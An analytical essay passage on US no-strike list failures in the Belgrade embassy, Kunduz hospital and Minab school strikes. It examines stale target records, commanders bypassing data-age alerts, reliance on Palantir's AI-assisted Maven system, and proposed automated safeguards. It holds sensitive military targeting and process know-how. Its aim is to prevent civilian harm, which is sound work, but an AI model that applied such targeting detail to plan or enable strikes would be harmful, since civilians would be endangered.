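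Campbell was examining his own command, and he had final authority over the findings. He disapproved some of them as unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike. That is a defensible way to limit a report's scope, but defining cause so narrowly favors headquarters, because the crew that fires is always closer to the damage than a staff officer who failed to deliver a list. Votel's position was also awkward, because he headed US Special Operations Command at the time of the strike, decided on penalties for some of those involved, and then presented the investigation to the press as head of CENTCOM.

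Votel's briefing also shows why the documents matter more than the summaries, because someone who read only the briefing would have blamed bad luck for much of what was ordinary neglect. Votel told reporters that the list was not loaded onto the aircraft because the mission had launched more than an hour early. But the responsible headquarters already had the data the day before, and its e-mail to the crew had gone undelivered well before any equipment failed.

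### Punishment after both strikes

In April 2000, eleven months after the embassy strike, the CIA fired one mid-level employee and conceded that people at all levels were to blame (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*). Six others, including a senior manager, received spoken or written reprimands (Symonds, 2000, *CIA disciplines seven officers over NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy*). China's foreign ministry said the US had told it that eight people were disciplined. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Tenet acted after Myers had asked him for comment. All those punished worked for the CIA, although the embassy's old address was in other organisations' databases. The penalties therefore fit the error in locating the target much better than the failure of the no-strike list.

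After Kunduz, the investigators identified 16 service members, one of them a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Campbell dealt with 12 and passed five to Votel, one of them an officer he had already removed from command. The penalties ranged from retraining and counselling to reprimands and loss of command, and three of the aircrew had to go before flight certification review boards. Nobody faced a court martial. CENTCOM did not say which failure each person was disciplined for, so it isn't clear whether anyone was punished for not getting the list to the crew.

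Campbell had concluded that some of those involved broke the law of armed conflict, but CENTCOM rejected the label "war crime", which it said was "typically reserved for intentional acts". The Intercept countered by citing the Red Cross's definition, which includes reckless violations, and the US military's own law of war manual, which notes a long-standing usage in which any violation of the law of war counts as a war crime.

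Both sides can accept that the crew didn't know it was firing on a hospital, but they disagree about how far that ignorance excuses the crew. If only intent counts, a crew that never checks the no-strike list is legally safer than one that checks it and hesitates. If recklessness counts, investigators have to ask why the crew fired without the list and what happened to the camera operator's doubts. Reprimands give people some reason to check the list, but less than a criminal charge would.

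### Which facts about the lists hold up

| Fact | Who vouches for it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some US government employees knew the embassy's real address | US officials | Nobody |
| US databases had only the old address | US officials | China and, indirectly, unnamed NATO officers |
| The reviewers' search did not show the embassy | US officials | China, as implausible |
| A NATO map showed the embassy correctly | One unnamed NATO officer | US officials deny the wider story |
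| The Kunduz hospital was on the list at the right place | US officials, who also confirm that MSF sent correct coordinates | Nobody |
| The gunship's crew did not have the list | US officials | Nobody |
| A headquarters with the list heard the target's coordinates before the first round | US investigators, who had only a garbled recording | Nobody |

US officials are the main or only source for most of these facts, but the hospital's correct entry in Kunduz is better established than the embassy's outdated one in Belgrade. The military gained nothing by admitting that it had the hospital's correct location and failed to use it. An invented story would more likely have blamed MSF for sending the wrong coordinates. In Belgrade, the admission that the databases were out of date was embarrassing, but much less so than a deliberate attack on an embassy would have been, so officials had something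 to gain from it.

The best evidence on Belgrade would be a copy of the embassy's database record as it stood on 7 May 1999, with the date of every change. A stale record would show the old address and no edits since the embassy's move. If someone had removed the embassy in April, the change history should show that, unless the agencies kept no history or somebody altered it.

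## Keeping the records current: the repairs and the Minab school strike

After the embassy bombing, US officials promised that the agencies would correct urgent errors in the no-strike records quickly, that government employees would have to report when a foreign embassy moved, and that the US would ask other governments where their buildings were. In response to the Kunduz strike, General Votel said the military would require aircraft to carry preloaded no-strike data, according to the Portland Press Herald. General Campbell recommended a written procedure for using the no-strike list.

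Any of the first three repairs could have put the embassy into the database at its new address, and preloaded data could have shown the Kunduz crew that their target was a hospital. But there is little public evidence that anyone made the repairs.

The best evidence that the 1999 promises were kept is the reporting procedure in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction. This is an improvement on 1999, when no one was specifically responsible for reporting that the embassy had moved. Checking whether people use the procedure would require figures such as the average age of a no-strike entry, which the military does not normally publish.

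Progress was slow at first. In November 1999, six months after the bombing, a senior intelligence official told reporters that the agencies still had to find out why the databases had been out of date, according to Hess. The following May, an unnamed military intelligence official had seen a slight improvement in how the agencies worked together. A House committee had just approved more money for technology at NIMA, the mapping agency. But Tenet's strategy document, which predated the bombing, had conceded that the agencies lacked the means to cover the whole world and would have to take "calculated risks in some areas". In practice, this meant that records for countries nobody expected to bomb would continue to go out of date.

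The evidence for the repairs after Kunduz is mostly Votel's own account. He didn't mention that preloaded data are a copy, so an aircraft misses any correction made after loading. MSF's three other sites in Kunduz were added to the no-strike list almost three weeks after the strike, so a gunship with perfectly loaded data that night would still have lacked them. A copy also can't include a site that is missing from the national database.

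### One database for targets and protected sites

That database is still MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in information. When a new satellite photograph shows a change, someone has to notice it and update the record. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described "long-standing deficiencies" in MIDB and called it "unable to meet current needs", according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times.

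Former intelligence officials told Bloomberg that when the military suddenly needed records on Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the data turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. They said that from 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies set out to update the records of several thousand old targets there, and the most critical ones alone took more than a year. Tenet had warned against this habit of catching up after a crisis had begun. Catching up can work if the crisis develops slowly enough, as it did with North Korea, but if a government decides on war within weeks, its military will have to use the records it already has.

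The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs MIDB and is responsible for its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is supposed to automate more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. Bloomberg's reporters also read the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, a non-public document revised in April 2026. It still names MIDB as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. The doctrine says that "no single interoperable solution" connects the many systems used in targeting, and it tells forces not to rely on local databases.

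Keeping both lists in one database lets analysts see targets and protected sites together, but it also means that one wrong function code affects both lists. If a school is coded as a naval facility, it can appear among the possible targets, and it will not appear when someone searches the database for schools. There is also no second record of the school to contradict the wrong one. In Belgrade there were at least two separate claims to compare, one about the directorate and one about the embassy, and a correct embassy record would have contradicted the false target.

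MARS may not solve this. Straight Arrow News names both MIDB and MARS as sources of the old intelligence that US forces used in Iran. Moving old records into a new system also moves their mistakes, unless someone checks the records during the transfer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m., according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound and another on the school, which is next to the compound's northwest corner. Officials later told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit the school building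 and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school had once been part of the compound. Commercial satellite images show how the two separated:

| Year | What the images show | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | Straight Arrow News |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | Straight Arrow News |
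| 2017 | The dividing walls appear complete | Los Angeles Times |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible | Newswav |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Los Angeles Times |
| 2022–2024 | A nearby clinic gets a wall of its own | Newswav |

The US database still listed the site as a naval facility. Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated DIA data. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post the same thing, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also published.

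This closely fits the definition of a stale record. An analyst who described the compound as a naval facility in 2013 may well have been right. The Joint Chiefs' instruction requires a separate entry even for a school inside a military base, so a school with its own wall and gate plainly needed one. An entry coded as a school would have come up in the query that analysts use to start a no-strike list. Under the old description, the school was almost certainly missing from that list.

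The missiles apparently hit the locations officers had chosen. In Belgrade, the officer had looked for the right organisation but marked the wrong building. At Minab, the coordinates matched the building, and only the description of it was wrong. Comparing the coordinates with the database, however carefully, would therefore not have revealed the error.

### A correct remark in the wrong system

According to Bloomberg's sources, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and made a note of it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. The New York Times, cited by Bloomberg, reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

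Other people reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the record. Bloomberg's sources did not explain what these reviews involved. A reviewer who checks only whether a building still stands at the coordinates will miss the error. The reviewer also has to ask whether it is still a naval facility and what the evidence for that is. The formal reviewers of the Belgrade target never questioned the evidence that the building was the directorate, although one intelligence officer outside those reviews did.

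The Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. That imagery would date from about 2019, and the wall, the separate entrance and the painted playground were all there by 2018. If the figure is right and the pictures were sharp enough, the officials had evidence of a school. The function code was older than the pictures, and nobody had used them to correct it.

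The officials may have used newer images for the collateral damage estimate, which has its own limit on the age of imagery. But newer images would not have helped much if the analyst looked only for protected buildings around the target, because the school was the target.

As in Belgrade, the US government had the right information somewhere. The 1997 report that gave the embassy's address was about another subject, but the Minab remark was about the site on the target list, and its author was looking at it as a possible target. This makes the failure worse but also easier to repair. The agencies would only have to connect the two tools and require someone to answer each remark before the record can support a strike.

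At least two systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the official database, according to the Los Angeles Times. So those systems may contain other remarks like the one about Minab, and searching for them would not require new satellite images.

### Warnings that the records were old

In July CNN reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the decisions, that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform warning that records needed checking again. This had no counterpart in Belgrade. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, quotes CNN's wording that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the three sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly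 to the strike on the school.

According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of CNN's report, much of the intelligence behind the first targets, including the data on the naval facility, was more than ten years old. Analysts had begun to update the records but had not finished. They started with mobile targets and the most threatening ones and left fixed sites until later.

That order makes sense for finding a target, because a mobile missile launcher may have moved since yesterday, while a building will be where it was ten years ago. But a building's users can change, and the attacker most needs to know who is inside. As in the years before the Belgrade strike, the agencies put threats to American forces first.

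A small calculation shows the risk in a long list of old records. Suppose one fixed site in a hundred changes its use each year (an invented figure). The share that has changed after ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 per cent. On a list of 1,000 such sites, about 96 descriptions would be wrong. If only one site in a thousand changes each year, about ten would be wrong. Most of these would not be schools, since a barracks can just as easily become a warehouse. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and at that scale even a rare kind of error is likely to occur.

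In the commanders' defense, if the system flagged most of the records, they couldn't tell from the alerts which few were wrong, and obeying every alert would have left them hardly any targets. Repeating the North Korean effort would have taken months. The published accounts also don't make clear whether the school's own record carried an alert or whether the warnings concerned the Iranian data in general.

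But commanders could have ordered a partial review that checked only whether each fixed site still looked like what the database described. If each check takes half an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about two working days for 30 analysts. Holding back the strike on the school would also have made very little difference to the operation, because at least six other hits landed inside the same naval compound.

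Under the doctrine that Bloomberg's reporters read, a commander who has a target list may order "target vetting", but does not have to. In vetting, officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a war, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command did vet targets before the campaign. If the school was among them, either the vetting failed to identify it as a school or someone set the result aside.

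In the Belgrade case, the reviewers assumed the database was accurate, and nothing on their screens indicated otherwise. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders in 2026 had a warning, but the check did not stop the strike. Better record-keeping would have fixed the Belgrade problem. The 2026 problem also calls for a rule about who may override an alert, with a named person recording the reason for each target. That rule would at least have made someone look at the school's record once before the strike.

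### Fewer people to look again

The Pentagon also had teams of civilian harm mitigation specialists, whose job is to map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. About 200 people worked on this at one point, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of ProPublica's reporting.

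Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that no member of the team had reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning.

Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether a review, which was routine but not mandatory, would have exposed the error. Ten people could hardly have examined more than 1,000 targets closely in a few days, and they might have left a building listed as a naval facility until last. But anyone mapping the civilians around the compound would have been looking for a playground, and one was plainly visible. A full team would have had a better chance of finding the error, though nobody can say how much better.

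With fewer people and less time, some staff at Central Command relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted platform built by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. The Los Angeles Times reported that before the war, staff used it to prepare lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Maven received the school's old classification and included the school among the targets it recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear why they expected this.

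Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, but if the staff thought the software was checking the records and the company thought the government was, nobody was checking them. Palantir has since added functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

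CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. CNN reported that commanders knew the data were old and went ahead, while Bloomberg reported that staff trusted the software to flag old data. The two accounts could describe different people, since the staff who assemble a list are not the commanders who approve it. The alerts could also have been in a different system from the one the staff were watching. The remedy would be a stricter rule if someone ignored an alert, or a better way of delivering alerts if they never reached the right person.

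### The dead and the American position

Counts of the dead vary:

| Source | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Other news reports give totals between these, and an earlier Bloomberg article put the number at nearly 200. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from the clinic. This count is probably closer to the truth than the Iranian state media's, because the prosecutor, an Iranian official, had no obvious reason to publish a lower number than theirs. Amnesty's figures match the prosecutor's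 and may come from the same count.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July Trump told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but he also suggested, without offering evidence, that the images of the fragments might be AI-generated. He doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened. Other officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians.

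That last statement doesn't address the main accusation, which is that US forces failed to check the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It evidently did not limit the term "war crime" to intentional acts, as Central Command had after Kunduz. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having accomplished nothing for human rights.

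If the warnings were as clear as CNN's sources claim, they considerably strengthen the mission's case. A commander who goes ahead after reading an alert that a record is out of date has knowingly accepted a risk to the people in the building, rather than simply made a mistake.

### The inquiry that nobody has published

Six weeks after the embassy bombing, Pickering presented a detailed explanation in Beijing. The Kunduz report came out, with redactions, almost seven months after that strike. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the US had still not said what caused it, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), in which the Russian news site 72news.ru summarizes an Atlantic article from 22 November.

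The delay continues even though Central Command has had an investigator's report since April. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. After the general submitted the report, a US official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

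Congress has tried to force the release of the report. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he released it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the US would publish the results when the time came (РИА Новости, *Хегсет*, 2026).

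The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline more easily than a fixed date, because the 30 days begin only when it decides that the investigation is finished. It still calls the investigation ongoing, although officials have told Bloomberg that it has been all but complete for months.

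Until the Pentagon's report appears, most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed sources. The main exceptions are the satellite images and missile fragments, which show that the building was recognisably a school and that an American missile hit it. The claim that the target record was out of date is nearly as well supported, since several news organisations reported it separately and it would explain why anyone aimed at a school. The account of the 2019 remark relies on unnamed sources, though Bloomberg and the Times both reported a version of it. The claim that alerts were bypassed depends most heavily on CNN's three sources. It is also the claim the Pentagon's report could most easily confirm or refute, because a targeting platform should have a log of who dismissed an alert and when.

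The military has also skipped one of its routine checks. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a "battle damage assessment" in three phases. Within a week, they had finished the first two, which establish whether the weapon hit its intended target and what it damaged. The third is a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, usually by DIA analysts. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this phase by early July. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, while another source said both could have been done at the same time.

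This matters because DIA maintains the database that contained the error about the school and has to correct it. A third-phase review would have given the agency the site's full history, and might have led its analysts to look for similar errors elsewhere. Instead, Central Command has restricted access to the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources. They said the interviews contained information that could help commanders avoid mistakes, and US forces were still striking Iran at the time.

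## Building and testing an automated check on curated target data

The idea that software should check a strike before a weapon fires is older than Maven. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, a 2009 paper by Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist Ronald Arkin with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, describes one such design. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the weapon and the part of an armed robot that proposes to fire. It stores prohibitions based on the laws of war and obligations based on the mission's orders, both in a form a computer can evaluate. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition rules it out. A later step looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to the surroundings.

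In one of their simulations, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. A rule forbids attacks close to cultural landmarks, so the governor withholds fire. To apply that rule, the software needs data on the cemetery's location and boundaries, the classification of cemeteries as landmarks, and the fighters' position. The researchers could supply all of this because they had put the cemetery into the simulation. In a real city, most of it would have to come from something like a no-strike list.

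The robot does nothing without an obligation to fire, so the design fails closed when permission is missing. It fails open when site data is missing, because a rule about landmarks can forbid an attack only if the landmark is on record. Otherwise the software finds no violation. Such a governor would have treated the Chinese embassy as an unprotected building and the Minab school as a naval facility. In Kunduz it would have had one real advantage, because software next to the weapon gets the aim point directly rather than over the radio, but it would still have needed the no-strike list on board.

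### The 2026 changes to Maven

Central Command left the decision to strike to people and gave them more warnings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September 2026 that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the Minab strike. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and contradictions, and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also added more open sources on civilian activity around targets and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

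The changes address the right problem, because the Minab planners had no flag on a "naval facility" that had a football pitch. But neither this account nor the one by 72news.ru, which credits Bloomberg with the story, gives figures on how often the flags appear when they should. According to 72news.ru, some defence officials and experts privately think the chance of another Minab is still high.

Maven also can't correct the authoritative database on its own. This limit is sensible, because software that could rewrite function codes could mistakenly relabel a school as a naval facility. But a flag in Maven doesn't change the official record until a person acts on it. Until then, anyone who queries the database directly or through another system will still get the old description. The analyst's remark about the Minab site in 2019 had the same problem.

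A designer could let the software suspend a record but not rewrite it. The software would mark the record "disputed" in the database, every system that used the record would receive that mark, and only an analyst could remove it. Sometimes this would delay a strike on a real barracks, which is usually a much smaller harm than bombing a school. Provisional protection has a precedent, since the Joint Chiefs' instruction already lets a command add a threatened site to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it.

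### Four conditions for a heeded warning

For a check to save a protected building, the building's record has to be right, the list has to be available, someone has to submit the actual aim point, and the people in charge have to heed the warning. The chance that all this happens is

P = P(record right) × P(list available) × P(aim point submitted) × P(warning heeded)

where each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. As an illustration, if each is 0.95, the product is about 0.81. Nearly one in five protected buildings that someone targets by mistake would then go without a heeded warning, although every part of the system looks reliable.

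In practice, a different office would probably measure each of the four rates, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are unrelated. That assumption does little harm here, because four rates of 95 per cent give an overall rate of at least 80 per cent however the failures overlap, and 95 per cent if they all fall on the same occasions.

The weakest condition limits how much improving the others can help. If people heed only half the warnings and the other three rates stay at 0.95, the overall chance is 0.43, and perfect records would raise it only to 0.45.

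### Counting sources that are really separate

A second list is an obvious remedy for bad records. Suppose there are 10,000 protected sites and each of two lists misses 5 per cent of them.

| How the lists are related | Sites missing from both | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 25 | 0.25% |
| One copied from the other | 500 | 5% |
| Half of each list's misses have a shared cause | About 256 | About 2.6% |

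In the last row, 250 sites are missing from both lists for the same reason, for example because nobody reports new clinics in one province. The lists' other omissions are unrelated, so only about six more sites are missing from both by chance. A third list with the same weakness would probably include those six sites but none of the 250.

Copying also spoils a standard estimate of how many sites are missing. Suppose two lists each contain 950 hospitals, with 903 on both. The first list then has about 95 per cent of the hospitals on the second. If the lists are independent, it presumably has about 95 per cent of all hospitals, so there are about 1,000 in total and each list lacks about 50. If the second list is a copy, all 950 match, the same calculation gives a total of 950, and no hospitals appear to be missing. The reviewers in the Belgrade case drew a similar conclusion from databases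 that agreed with one another.

A check should count the original sources of a piece of information, not the databases that contain it. Each entry needs a note of its origin, such as a survey, a photograph or a report from the site's owner. If two entries come from the same pencil mark on a map, the display should show one source. The check should also trace public maps to their origins, because publishers copy from one another too.

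Some public maps also let anyone edit them, so an army could mark its barracks as a clinic. The check should therefore use public maps only to raise warnings, never to clear a target for attack. An analyst would then lose some time on a fake clinic, and a real clinic missing from the map would be at no greater risk than without the check.

Reviewers of a target aren't independent either if they all start with the same label. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the Minab site, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. A blind review, in which an analyst gets the photograph without the function code and has to identify the building, would have been a better test.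 An analyst who has been told that it is a naval facility only has to check that nothing in the photograph rules this out, and a walled two-storey building could have many uses.

### Showing old records and empty results

If 2 per cent of sites change their use each year, which is an invented rate, the share of seven-year-old records that are wrong is

1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent, if nobody corrects them in the meantime. Seven years is the reported age of the imagery that targeting officials used for Minab. At the same rate, an age limit of two and a half years would keep the share of wrong records at or below 5 per cent, and a limit of six months would keep it at about 1 per cent. The real rate surely differs between an embassy and a warehouse, and between a quiet province and a city at war. A designer can estimate it by re-examining a random sample of old records, and should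 do so before choosing a limit.

The limit also has to run from the date when someone last confirmed the building's use from evidence cited in the record. Editing the entry, opening it or looking at the site should not reset that date. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake would make an old record look new. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several more times after 2019, and if each review had reset the date, the record would have looked current on the day of the strike. Moving an entry from MIDB to MARS should not change the date either.

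An empty search result needs a similar explanation. A search around a target can come back without a protected site for several reasons, and the display should keep them apart:

| What the check displays | What the planner should do |
|---|---|
| Every building nearby recently identified, none protected | Continue with the other reviews |
| Some buildings unidentified, or identified too long ago | Identify them first |
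| No survey of this area | Treat the area as unknown |
| List missing or out of reach | Apply the rule for a missing list |

Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow, and shows friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an undated article. With only those two colours, a street where analysts have identified every building would look the same as one nobody has examined. A third colour for unidentified buildings would have marked the embassy's site in Belgrade before the officer mistook it for the directorate.

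Software can also look for changes in satellite pictures. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and commonly send any anomaly to computer vision software that compares images pixel by pixel. The military experts it consulted didn't know whether anyone had requested this for Minab. For a list of 1,000 targets, the software should instead compare images of every target and send the differences to people, because otherwise it checks only the places where a person has already noticed something.

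The earlier image in the comparison has to be the one on which the military classification was based. At Minab, comparing an image from January 2026 with one from the previous year would probably have shown no important change, because the school's walls and playground were years old.

### Which coordinates to submit, and when

The check should compare both the requested location and the aim point with the no-strike list, and then with each other. The software should take the aim point from the fire control system, because a person entering it by hand may repeat the requested coordinates. If the aim point moves more than a set distance after clearance, the clearance should lapse.

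Aim points can be inaccurate too. The gunship over Kunduz first pointed its camera about 330 metres off, so any coordinates it calculated for the hospital from that orbit could have been equally wrong. A check should therefore search a wider circle when the sensors are less accurate and run again when they improve. But a circle with a radius of 330 metres covers about 120 times the area of one with a radius of 30 metres, so in a city it will include many more protected sites that have nothing to do with the target.

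Defense One (2026) describes the steps in a planned strike after a target enters the database: a specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units. If the check runs only at the beginning, a later correction may never reach the plan. The check should run again at each of these steps and shortly before launch. Correcting a record should also trigger a search for every plan that uses it, so that planners don't have to remember to ask.

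### When the list is missing

If software had locked the gunship's weapons until someone loaded a no-strike list, the gunship could not have destroyed the Kunduz hospital. But the lock would also have left the soldiers in the police compound without air support, since their earlier air support had run out of ammunition. If the Taliban had broken in and killed them, the people who insisted on the lock would have shared the responsibility.

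A missing list, for example after a data link fails, also differs from a warning because it gives no evidence about the target. When a hospital calls to report an attack, the chance that the target is a hospital goes up sharply.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one called-in strike in 200 would hit a protected site by mistake, and that a working check would prevent 80 per cent of these errors. Blocking every strike for which the list is missing would then prevent one such error for every 250 strikes blocked. If the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, sparing one hospital is worth 250 delays. If soldiers need the strikes to survive, as was common around Kunduz, even a few disasters among the 250 could kill more people than the rule saves.

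The default should therefore depend on the type of strike. For a planned attack, the check should fail closed. When troops are under fire, it can fail open, but only for strikes on attackers or firing positions that someone can see, and with a check by voice if the radio works and time allows. A strike on a quiet building that a crew has watched for an hour should be treated as a planned attack, even if the requester calls it self-defence.

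Keeping a copy of the whole region's no-strike list on each aircraft at all times would also make a missing list rare. If each entry takes 200 bytes, 100,000 sites need only 20 megabytes. Crews would need to load only the latest changes before takeoff. An enemy who captured the copy would learn which buildings US forces avoid, though the locations of most schools and hospitals are already publicly known. The copy should display its date, but even one several months old would have shown the Kunduz hospital.

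### Leaving time to heed a warning

Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that before the war with Iran, US staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in a few days, work they previously had weeks or months to do.

The newspaper doesn't report how long anyone spent on each target, but a lawyer or commander who had to review 1,000 targets in five ten-hour days would have three minutes for each. If the check flags 5 per cent of the targets and each flag takes an hour to resolve, the flags alone would take up all 50 hours. If it flags half of them, one person would need 500 hours. Reviewers under that pressure will start dismissing flags unread, and CNN's sources say that commanders did bypass warnings before the Iran war.

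A designer therefore has to limit false alarms and plan for the staff needed to handle the rest. The software can rank flags so that a possible school comes before a possible empty warehouse. It can also move a target with an unanswered flag to the next day's list, so that the strike is delayed rather than cleared if staff run out of time.

Finding the staff may be harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. One of them,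 Steven Feldstein, said that the military uses these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If commanders judge such a system by the number of targets it produces, they will see every flag the check raises as a loss of output.

The contract for a new check should also specify who has to find each kind of error, who has to respond when one is flagged, and how quickly. Palantir, quoted in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, denied responsibility for the data, and its contract may not have assigned it any.

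### Four remedies replayed on three strikes

The table gives a judgement on whether each remedy, added on its own, would have produced a warning before the weapons hit.

| Remedy | Belgrade | Kunduz | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster matching | No | Possibly, in the last minute | No |
| Cross-check with public maps | Uncertain in 1999, probable now | Not at the requested location | Probably |
| Submission of the aim point | No | Yes, if the list is available | No |
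| Block on stale records | Only if it covers the whole neighbourhood | No | Yes, if it uses the right date |

Faster matching would have helped least. The planners of the Belgrade and Minab strikes had time to search their databases, but the databases were wrong. In Kunduz, an automatic match might have alerted the air headquarters when the crew radioed the target's coordinates, but probably not in time.

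Comparing targets with public maps looks more promising. Some targeting experts hope that automated comparison with sites such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review, and the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June, according to the Los Angeles Times. At Minab, a map that labelled the school would have contradicted the target record. But the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*), so a warning that read only "school nearby" might have led planners to choose a more precise weapon and then aim it at the school. The warning has to make clear that the school itself may be the aim point.

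For Belgrade, the result of an automated check would depend on which public source it used, because the maps and the phone book disagreed. A check that flagged such disagreements would have caught the error. In Kunduz, checking the requested location against a public map would not have helped, because that location was the intelligence compound. Checking the aim point against the map could have helped, but so could checking it against the existing no-strike list.

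Submitting the aim point would have worked very well in Kunduz but not in the other two cases, where the weapons hit the coordinates planners had approved.

A block on stale records would have been most useful at Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that the seven-year-old imagery did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. Whether or not the school was visible, an age limit of two or three years would have stopped planners from relying on that imagery, without anyone needing to spot a playground in it.

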